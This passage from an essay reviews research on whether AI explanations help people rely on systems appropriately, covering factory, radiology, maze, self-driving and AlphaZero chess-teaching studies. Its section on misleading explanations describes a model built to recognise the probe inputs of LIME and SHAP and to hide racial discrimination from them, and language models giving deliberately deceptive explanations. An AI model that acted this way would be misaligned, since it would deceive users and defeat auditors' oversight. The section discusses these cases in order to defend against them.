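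Participants nevertheless found the help more useful when it came with good explanations. On beer reviews, 70% rated the system's assistance useful when they saw hand-picked highlights, which also covered the opposing view when the system was unsure. Only 57% did when they saw just the system's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. A company relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the explanations worked.

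### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations have had their best results in experiments where people did their own jobs. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran one experiment at a Siemens factory, where workers looked at 200 pictures of electronic products and rejected the defective ones. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

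In both experiments, everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the item was to be faultless or the lungs to be clear. The experiments compared showing this score alone with showing it alongside a heatmap of the suspicious area. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on good cases and accuracy on bad ones, so that nobody could do well by approving everything.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
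|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the system when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the system when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, the heatmaps made workers better at both following right advice and overruling wrong advice. Such appropriate reliance is rare in these experiments. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the system alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers with heatmaps took no longer to decide than those without.

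The radiologists, by contrast, followed the system more often with heatmaps both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy still rose because the system was right much more often than it was wrong. They caught 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Overreliance seems to have been acceptable in this case, but it might not be with a less accurate system.

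Neither experiment had a group working without the system, so the results can't show how the pairs compare with unaided professionals. Participants also didn't answer before seeing the advice, and some who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway, so the percentages in the table aren't the two relative rates.

Heatmaps worked so well in the factory because the workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each item, so they could look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component was missing. A highlighted word in a beer review can't be checked this way. The next section covers this difference, along with other remedies for overreliance.

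### Averages over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A value around 0.2 is small and one around 0.5 is medium.

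On average, people with a system's help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So in a typical experiment, the most accurate choice was to let the better of the two work alone. The results varied enormously between experiments. There were also signs that studies in which the system helped people were more likely to be published, so 0.64 may be too high.

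Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference, nor did showing its confidence. What mattered was who was better to begin with:

| | Pair compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| Person better than the system | *g* = 0.46 |
| System better than the person | *g* = −0.54 |

One set of experiments illustrates this because the system was 73% accurate on two different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, which was worse than the system alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the system, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This skill would matter a great deal, since people made the final decision in nearly all the experiments.

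The finding supports part of the capability claim, since relative ability clearly affects what people gain from working with a system. It doesn't show that explanations are most useful when people and the system are equally able. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed explanations and relative ability separately, and they had too few studies to detect whether the usefulness of explanations depends on relative ability.

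*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically as studies appear, covers more recent studies than the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, with very little overlap. It also found that people performed better with a system's help than alone, but that the two together didn't outperform the better of them working alone. Unlike the 2024 analysis, it found that people improved more over working alone when the system gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

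This improvement is relative to people working alone, and it was larger when the system was stronger than they were. As the invented example shows, explanations can produce this kind of improvement by leading people to follow a better system more often. To show that explanations make trust appropriate, a study would need to report the two reliance rates, or at least show a gain over the system alone.

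A more hopeful explanation for the disappointing averages is that participants rarely had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people can't learn which explanations accompany good advice.

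Among results with explanations, the pair tended to do better than its stronger member alone when there was feedback (*g* = 0.30) and worse when there wasn't (*g* = −0.31). The estimate with feedback comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants got feedback after every review, and people working with the AI did better than either did alone, as Berger and colleagues would predict. But they did just as well without explanations, so feedback evidently doesn't guarantee that explanations add anything. Feedback is also easier to provide in an experiment than at work, where a radiologist may learn whether a diagnosis was right weeks later or never.

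### The most that an explanation can add

When an explanation fails to help, an experiment alone can't show whether people used it badly or whether it contained nothing useful. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) separate these possibilities by asking how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation. This imaginary person knows how often each pattern of information goes with each outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

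Let *X* be the information about a case, such as an X-ray, *Ŷ* the system's prediction and *Z* the explanation. Write *R* for the ideal decision-maker's average score with the information in brackets. Then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

so the explanation adds nothing. The reason is that the explanation method calculates *Z* from *X* and *Ŷ*. Someone who already has both, and can make perfect use of them, has everything that went into the explanation. If *X* includes everything the system saw, even the prediction adds nothing, and *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*) = *R*(*X*).

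Real people don't make perfect use of an X-ray. An explanation can help them by pointing to something they overlooked, but it can't take them beyond *R*(*X*), the best score that anyone could get from the case itself. (The theorem doesn't apply if the system has information that the user lacks. An explanation could then reveal something new.)

Guo and colleagues use this ceiling to define three quantities. In another invented example, the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" in 60 of 100 cases. An ideal decision-maker who studied the cases would get 90 right, people who see the system's prediction get 80, and people who also see the explanation get 82.

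- The theoretic value is what an ideal decision-maker gains from the case information over always giving the best single answer: 90 − 60 = 30.
- The human-complementary value is what remains to gain beyond the information already in people's decisions. If an ideal decision-maker could do no better with those decisions than adopt them, it is 90 − 80 = 10.
- The behavioural value is what people actually gain from the explanation: 82 − 80 = 2.

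The explanation has therefore raised the score by 2 of a possible 10 points. If people had already been scoring 89, even a perfect explanation could have added only 1 point, so an experimenter who found no benefit would have learned little about the explanation.

Applying this analysis to Bansal and colleagues' data makes their result much less surprising. The explanations of reviews contained almost no useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and the gains from the explanations ranged from −2 to 1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the study began.

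They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people did badly without explanations and had far more to gain. Heatmaps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. Systems in such studies are usually far better than people at spotting fakes, so anything that makes people more willing to follow the system would raise their accuracy.

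The method can also be used for audits. Guo and colleagues had a language model act as an auditor and use features from a sparse autoencoder to decide whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information that an ideal auditor could use, but giving the simulated auditor five raised its accuracy by only 4 points. The agents in *AuditBench* had similar trouble acting on good evidence.

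The practical advice is to test people without explanations first, find out what information they miss, and choose explanations that provide it. Hullman's group at Northwestern University has adapted SHAP to highlight information that complements what the person already uses (Epistemic Decisions Lab, 2026).

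## Choosing explanations that users can check

A bank or hospital with a system about as accurate as its own staff has to decide what the staff will see beside each answer. It has five main options, which it can combine:

- Show how confident the system is.
- Show evidence that the staff can verify.
- Make the staff commit to an answer of their own first.
- Explain by contrast, setting the system's answer against the alternatives.
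- Show the answer with no explanation.

Most of the explanations in the previous section's experiments didn't help people tell good advice from bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of the exceptions. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than doing the task from scratch.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

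Their main example is a maze. The system's answer is that there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system draws its path, the user can quickly check whether it goes through a wall, and only has to solve the maze if it does.

Whether users can check an explanation depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. Fok and Weld describe two systems that both highlight text. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that states this, so a user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. The other labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends up calling the film terrible. A user can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which means doing the whole task themselves.

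The Siemens factory workers could check their heatmaps, but a radiologist shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to judge whether the patch is a lesion.

An explanation that users can't check in this way may still expose a blunder, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because systems often make mistakes for credible reasons, as with the film review. A system can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the user to reject a correct answer. Even a user who doesn't make that mistake has to start the task from the beginning.

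To support the theory, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification and the pair didn't beat the better of its two members. In five, the explanations did allow verification and the pair succeeded. In the remaining three, the pair succeeded even though the explanations didn't allow verification, but it also succeeded when people saw only the system's answer and confidence.

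That perfect fit is suspicious because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they could already read the results of the experiments they were classifying.

If the theory is right, even a very weak system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that identifies only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations always let users tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the system's correct answers and identify the other images unaided, reaching 10% + 80% of the remaining 90%, or 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Under the 2016 scheme, explanations from such a weak system would have been meant for researchers.

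### Experiments with mazes

Making checking slightly cheaper than solving isn't quite enough. Suppose the system is right with probability *s*, solving the task takes effort *w* and checking an answer takes effort *c*. A user who checks first, and solves the task only if the answer turns out to be wrong, spends on average

*c* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

This is less than *w* only if *c* < *s* × *w*. Checking has to take less than 80% of the effort of solving if the system is right 80% of the time, and less than 10% if it is right 10% of the time.

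Users can also copy the answer, which takes no effort but leaves them with the system's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh these strategies against each other, so overreliance is a choice that designers can influence. The table below compares the strategies in minutes, using invented figures for a system that is right 80% of the time. A mistake counts as 20 lost minutes, except in the last row, and users who solve or check make no mistakes.

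| | Copy | Solve alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (solving 1, checking 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Hard maze, clear explanation (solving 10, checking 1) | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Hard maze, awkward explanation (solving 10, checking 5) | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| The same, but a mistake costs 80 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

In the easy maze, people have little reason to copy the AI's answer, with or without an explanation. In the hard maze, copying is a better option for them than solving the maze themselves, so they will tend to copy if they get no explanation. A clear explanation makes checking the answer their best option, but an awkward one doesn't unless mistakes have worse consequences.

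Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions like these in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with advice from a simulated system that was right 80% of the time. People working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot studies. When the advice was wrong, the explanation showed a path that crossed a wall.

- Difficulty: highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too.
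- Readability: some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw it highlighted, and about as often as people with no explanation.
- Obvious errors: another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group followed wrong advice, though the group had only 15 people.
- Stakes: people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.
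- Value: in the last experiment, people put a higher price on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read.

This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because people's behaviour changed when the researchers changed how much effort it took. The written directions and the highlighted path contained the same information, so the difference must come from how hard each was to use.

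But mazes are almost ideal for the theory, because every wrong answer came with an error that anyone could see, like a path through a wall. In most tasks that people want AI to help with, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, an explanation cannot settle the answer, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

### Making people answer first

If users skip checks because they take effort, a designer can also remove the option to skip them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrows this idea from medicine, where cognitive forcing functions such as checklists and enforced pauses are meant to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too quickly.

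They showed 199 people photographs of meals. The task was to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. One group worked alone. Two groups saw a simulated system's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw the system's confidence when it was unsure. The other three groups had forcing designs:

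- People answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, supposedly while the system processed the image.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation straight away, but people still accepted some bad suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. The result is for the three designs as a group, so it doesn't show whether answering first would reduce overreliance by itself.

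Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to pick the one that leads to the most overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than people who don't, so forcing seems to help least the users who need it most.

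There is still good reason to have users answer before they see the system's suggestion, because this keeps the suggestion from anchoring their judgement. It may also have helped people catch bad predictions in the apartment-price experiments. But answering first doubles the work on every case, including the many in which the system is right, and staff in a hurry may learn to enter any answer just to get to the advice.

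### Contrast, confidence or no explanation

Explanations that compare the options help when the user has to judge which one is best. Fok and Weld change the maze task so that there are three exits and the user has to find the nearest. Drawing the path to the system's chosen exit no longer helps much, because the user can't see how far away the others are. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

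They offer this as a conjecture. Its weakness is that the user can compare the three lengths but has to trust that each path is the shortest way to its exit. If the system draws a needlessly long path to a rival exit, the comparison will favour the wrong answer. Showing the alternatives also gives the user more to read. A stricter version drops the recommendation, presents evidence for and against each option, and leaves the user to decide. That should reduce anchoring, but it is a kind of forcing and probably has the same drawbacks.

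Showing the system's confidence takes much less effort than explaining its answer. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, showing confidence alone worked about as well as showing confidence plus an explanation. It also suits tasks in which nobody can verify the answer in advance. If loan applicants similar to the one being considered repay 80% of the time, that figure is the most useful thing a lender can learn, and a list of important features may only make the prediction look more certain.

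A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration can fail badly on unusual cases, as KataGo's did under the ring attack.

The case for giving no explanation is strongest when users can't check the explanation and the system is clearly better than they are. An explanation would then mostly persuade them, and they might as well defer to the system. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which always counts following wrong advice as a mistake. They would judge reliance by what the user could reasonably expect at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the system, even in the rare cases where it turns out to be wrong.

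I think both standards are needed, since a deployer can't tell how well people catch errors without counting the ones they miss. Without explanations, users also lose a chance to notice that the system is using the wrong evidence, and under the EU's rules, some people affected by a decision are entitled to an explanation whether or not it helps the user.

### A self-driving car that displays its concepts

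Drivers have far less time to check an explanation than people solving mazes. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) built explanations into the part of a car that plans its movements. Nature published a revised version, with different user studies, in September 2026.

The original planner receives a description of the scene, including other road users and the map, and proposes several trajectories. It turns each trajectory, together with the scene, into a list of numbers *zᵢ*. A final layer *R* then scores each trajectory, *rᵢ* = *R*(*zᵢ*), for how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving.

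The new method, CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network), replaces the final layer with two others. A concept classifier *C* converts *zᵢ* into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new scoring layer *R′* sees only those values:

*rᵢ* = *R′*(*C*(*zᵢ*))

The researchers trained the classifier to match labelled scenes and trained the scoring layer to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. They did not change the rest of the network. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%. Because the scores depend only on the concept values, the display shows what determined the planner's choice.

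The names on the display are less reliable. In the 2024 version, when the classifier assigned a concept to a scene, it was right only 23% of the time on average, though it found 77% of the scenes to which a concept applied. A high value for "close to cyclist" could therefore affect the planner even when no cyclist is nearby.

Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a real car on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. They describe three situations:

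- The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again. (This test used a variant of the network in which the concepts didn't steer the car, so the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover it.)
- The car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there wasn't one. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place.
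- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver grew more cautious and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified, because the planner had no inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. The low value only gave the driver a reason to be suspicious, although MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits the explanations with revealing the fault. Because the classifier was so inaccurate, the low value could also have meant that the display was wrong.

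The cyclist case also shows that the explanations don't cover all of the car's braking. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the developers, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. That is true of the planner, but in this case the backup system braked, and no concept triggered it.

In the 2024 version, 120 people also took part in an online study based on the three situations. Those who saw the concepts agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guess than those who saw a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 versus 5.46). The difference is large, but the driver was wrong in all three situations, so the study couldn't show whether seeing the concepts would also make people agree less with a correct guess.

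The published studies tested prediction more directly. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved nine experts from Motional, the company that co-developed the system, and 30 non-experts. Another analysed results from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events. That study used recordings from public roads, but a person was driving the car at the time.

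Nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes, or that drivers can understand it early enough to intervene. The developers say that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. The cone test worked because the team could stop, remove the cone and try again. A driver at speed can't do that, so for now there is better evidence that CW-Net helps engineers find faults than that it helps drivers take over.

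### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can produce a readable justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Users can easily read the justification without checking it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

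That is encouraging for expressed uncertainty, as long as the model's internal confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct. If a model adds "I'm not sure" to every answer, users can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Sources can help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

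Both findings fit Fok and Weld's theory. A source lets the reader compare the answer with something outside the model, and a contradiction lets them see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. But a consistent explanation can still be false, and a link is useful only if it supports the claim and the reader opens it.

### Explanations designed to mislead

The explanations discussed so far are honest attempts to help. A company could also design explanations to win approval for a system that doesn't deserve it.

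*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how to mislead the two explanation methods in its title. Both methods explain a model by feeding it altered versions of a case, which often don't resemble real data. The researchers built a model that recognised these artificial cases. It discriminated by race on real people but used a harmless feature on the artificial cases, so the explanations highlighted the harmless feature.

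Language models make deception even easier. Danry and colleagues (2025) had people judge news headlines using explanations from a language model, some deliberately deceptive. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than the honest ones.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision if the user can verify the answer. Verification is also the best defence against deception. If a path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it is correct no matter who drew it or why. Verification protects users less when the evidence is incomplete. For example, a lender's system could cite three true facts in an applicant's favour and omit a bankruptcy.

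Deployers can take several precautions:

- Choose evidence that users can compare with something the vendor doesn't control, such as the original document or the product itself.
- Test the model on real records, changing one sensitive field at a time. This makes it harder for a model to recognise the test than when an explanation method generates artificial cases.
- Give some users a placebo, such as random highlights. If it increases their reliance as much as the real explanation does, the content isn't doing the work.
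- Record how long users spend on each explanation. If checking a loan file takes four minutes and staff approve each one in ten seconds, they aren't checking.

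## Extracting a stronger system's knowledge and teaching it to people

Someone who follows a stronger system's advice may make better decisions without getting better at the task, whereas teaching aims to improve the person's own ability. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) call this purpose "knowledge extraction" and measure it by how well people do afterwards on their own.

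Learning from a stronger system involves extracting its knowledge and teaching that knowledge to people. Researchers have mostly studied the teaching on tasks where people already know the answers, because it is then easy to check whether a pupil is right.

### Choosing the next example

The 2016 Grad-CAM paper cited *Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) for its teaching stage, which concerns superhuman systems. This is an odd choice, because *Becoming the Expert* opens by saying that people are extremely good at classifying images compared with machines. The study's computer had the right answers only because people had labelled the images. The paper's contribution to machine teaching is a method for choosing which examples to teach with.

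In each round of the lesson, the computer shows an image, the learner guesses its class, and the computer updates its estimate of what the learner knows. It then reveals the answer and picks the next image. To make this estimate, the computer assumes that the learner would classify similar images the same way. If a learner misnames a butterfly, the computer predicts the same mistake for butterflies that look much like it.

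To pick the next image, the computer supposes that the learner classifies a candidate correctly, updates its estimate accordingly, and adds up the errors it would still expect:

remaining error = Σ (1 − *P*(*i*)), summing over all images not yet used for teaching

Here *P*(*i*) is the estimated probability that the learner would classify image *i* correctly. The computer shows whichever candidate gives the lowest total.

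In an invented example, six images are left. The learner has a 50% chance of getting each of the five typical images right, and a 10% chance with the sixth, which is atypical. Teaching the atypical image fixes only that image and leaves 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 expected errors. Teaching a typical image also raises the learner's chance on each of the other four typical images to, say, 80%, which leaves 4 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.7 expected errors. The computer therefore shows a typical image. An older strategy, which always shows the image the learner is most likely to get wrong, would pick the atypical one.

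Johns and colleagues tested five strategies on people recruited online, with 25 to 35 people for each combination of strategy and topic. The topics were Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed creatures and leaves. Learners saw three teaching images per class and then took a test on new images.

| How the computer chose teaching images | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Lowest remaining error, given the learner's answers | 73% |
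| At random | 67% |
| The image that the learner was most likely to get wrong | 66% |
| Lowest remaining error, in an order fixed beforehand | 64% |
| The most typical images of each class, repeatedly | 58% |

The fixed order came from applying the same formula to a hypothetical learner who answered every question correctly. It did no better than random choice, so the benefit seems to have come from responding to each learner's actual mistakes.

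The method came joint second on leaves. Each class was a genus whose species had different-looking leaves, and learners tended to fix on one species and assume the rest looked the same. The computer's model of the learner didn't account for this tendency.

### Adding visual explanations

A learner who is told only the right name still has to work out which part of the image mattered. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) added heatmaps that highlight the relevant part, using a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Their full method also chose the images, favouring ones that would rule out wrong ideas, resembled the rest of their class, and had heatmaps with small, sharp highlights. Unlike the 2015 method, it gave every learner the same sequence.

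About 40 online learners took part in each condition. They studied 20 images and then classified 20 new ones without heatmaps or feedback.

| | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | Chosen images | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (5 species) | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Eye scans (3 diagnoses) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters (3) | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

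The first two columns differ only in the heatmaps, which added between 2 and 12 percentage points. The gain was small for butterflies and large for the other two subjects.

Heatmaps are weak evidence of what a network relies on, but that matters less when they are used for teaching. If a highlighted patch helps people recognise a diseased retina, it is useful for teaching whether or not the network used it. Faithfulness becomes important when people want to learn how a stronger system does something that no person can do.

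The full method failed on Chinese characters. Its fourth teaching image belonged to the same class as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the network's measure of visual similarity didn't match people's judgments. They had 51 online workers group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the lesson around those groupings, and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. The score rose to 65.4%, but they made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

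A machine teacher therefore needs a good model of its pupil as well as the right answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems that make scientific discoveries should likewise model what each scientist already knows and adapt their teaching to it.

### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Nobody has a list of what a superhuman system knows, so anyone who wants to teach that knowledge to people must first find it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the final version of their 2023 paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find unnamed concepts in a chess program and teach them to some of the world's best players.

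AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the network represents many human chess concepts even though it was never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues later set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

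They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was rated 75 points higher, so by the standard rating formula it should score about 61% against the other. The differences between two such strong players are probably subtle.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that it had considered and rejected. At each step *t* along a line, the network has a list of activations. Call the list *z⁺ₜ* on the chosen line and *z⁻ₜ* on the rejected one. The researchers looked for a concept vector *v* for which

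*v* · *z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v* · *z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition therefore requires the concept to be at least as strong on the chosen line as on the rejected one at every step. For a concept the plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Many vectors can meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This makes most entries zero and strips out whatever the concept doesn't need. (A vector of nothing but zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so in practice the method needs a margin by which the chosen line must win.)

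Here is an invented case with three activations and a margin of 1:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 1) |

The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives exactly 1 at both steps. So does (0, −2, −1), but the method picks the first vector because the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 3. In effect, this explanation is that AlphaZero preferred this line because it raised the first activation. In the real network, one of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations. They also added rejected lines that branched off later in the plan, to make it less likely that a vector fitted by luck.

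Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the 2023 version of their paper, they report that vectors for strategic themes met the conditions in at least 90% of new test cases, compared with about 75% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. When they pushed the network's activations towards the vector for a theme, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme. This is useful evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the vectors can affect AlphaZero's play.

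### Two filters

The search produced a large number of vectors. Many represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept favours AlphaZero's chosen line. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's top move less than 20% of the time on these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

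Novelty came next. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic building blocks from each. They tried to rebuild every concept vector from each set:

novelty = error using human blocks − error using AlphaZero's blocks

A concept passed only if this number was positive however many blocks they used. The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

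The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. It compares how well human games and AlphaZero's games explain a concept, so a concept can pass even if the human games do almost as well. It also measures what appears in grandmasters' games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely has a chance to be played.

### One of the puzzles

In one puzzle, White wants to bring a bishop into play. The grandmaster moved it straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, where Black would be tempted to chase it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop would then retreat to the square the grandmaster chose.

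This harms Black, although it looks like a waste of time because the bishop ends up in the same place and Black gets a free move. Black uses that move to push a pawn that helped shelter the king, and the pawn can't go back. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, trading 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White then brings out more pieces instead of attacking at once. With the pawn pushed forward, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better. If the pawn has stayed at home, the same sacrifice loses.

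Strong players already know the trick of provoking a pawn move. Schut and colleagues think the new element is combining it with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever.

They found it hard to say what this puzzle has in common with others on the same concept. In one of those, White advances a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. Schut's thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), divides knowledge extraction into four stages: decide what the explanation must be like, locate the concept, check that it influences the model, and translate it into a form that people can understand. For the last stage, the chess study let the pupils work out the pattern from examples instead of putting it into words.

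### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, in three phases:

1. They solved puzzles without help, to set a baseline.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers never told them which puzzles belonged together. These are the results, without names, as in the paper:

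| Grandmaster | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The 2025 version gives the last score as 7 of 15. However, it also states a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the 2023 version.)

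All four improved, and together they nearly doubled their score. But there are several reasons to doubt that learning the concepts caused the improvement.

The study's most serious weakness is that it had no control group. Nobody took both tests with no lesson in between, or with a lesson on unrelated positions. By the third phase, each grandmaster had seen at least a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero often rejected the natural move, so they could have raised their scores just by distrusting their first idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that grandmasters already look for unobvious moves. That may be right, but a control group would have settled the question. They did use a suitable control for the student network, when they compared concept positions with random ones.

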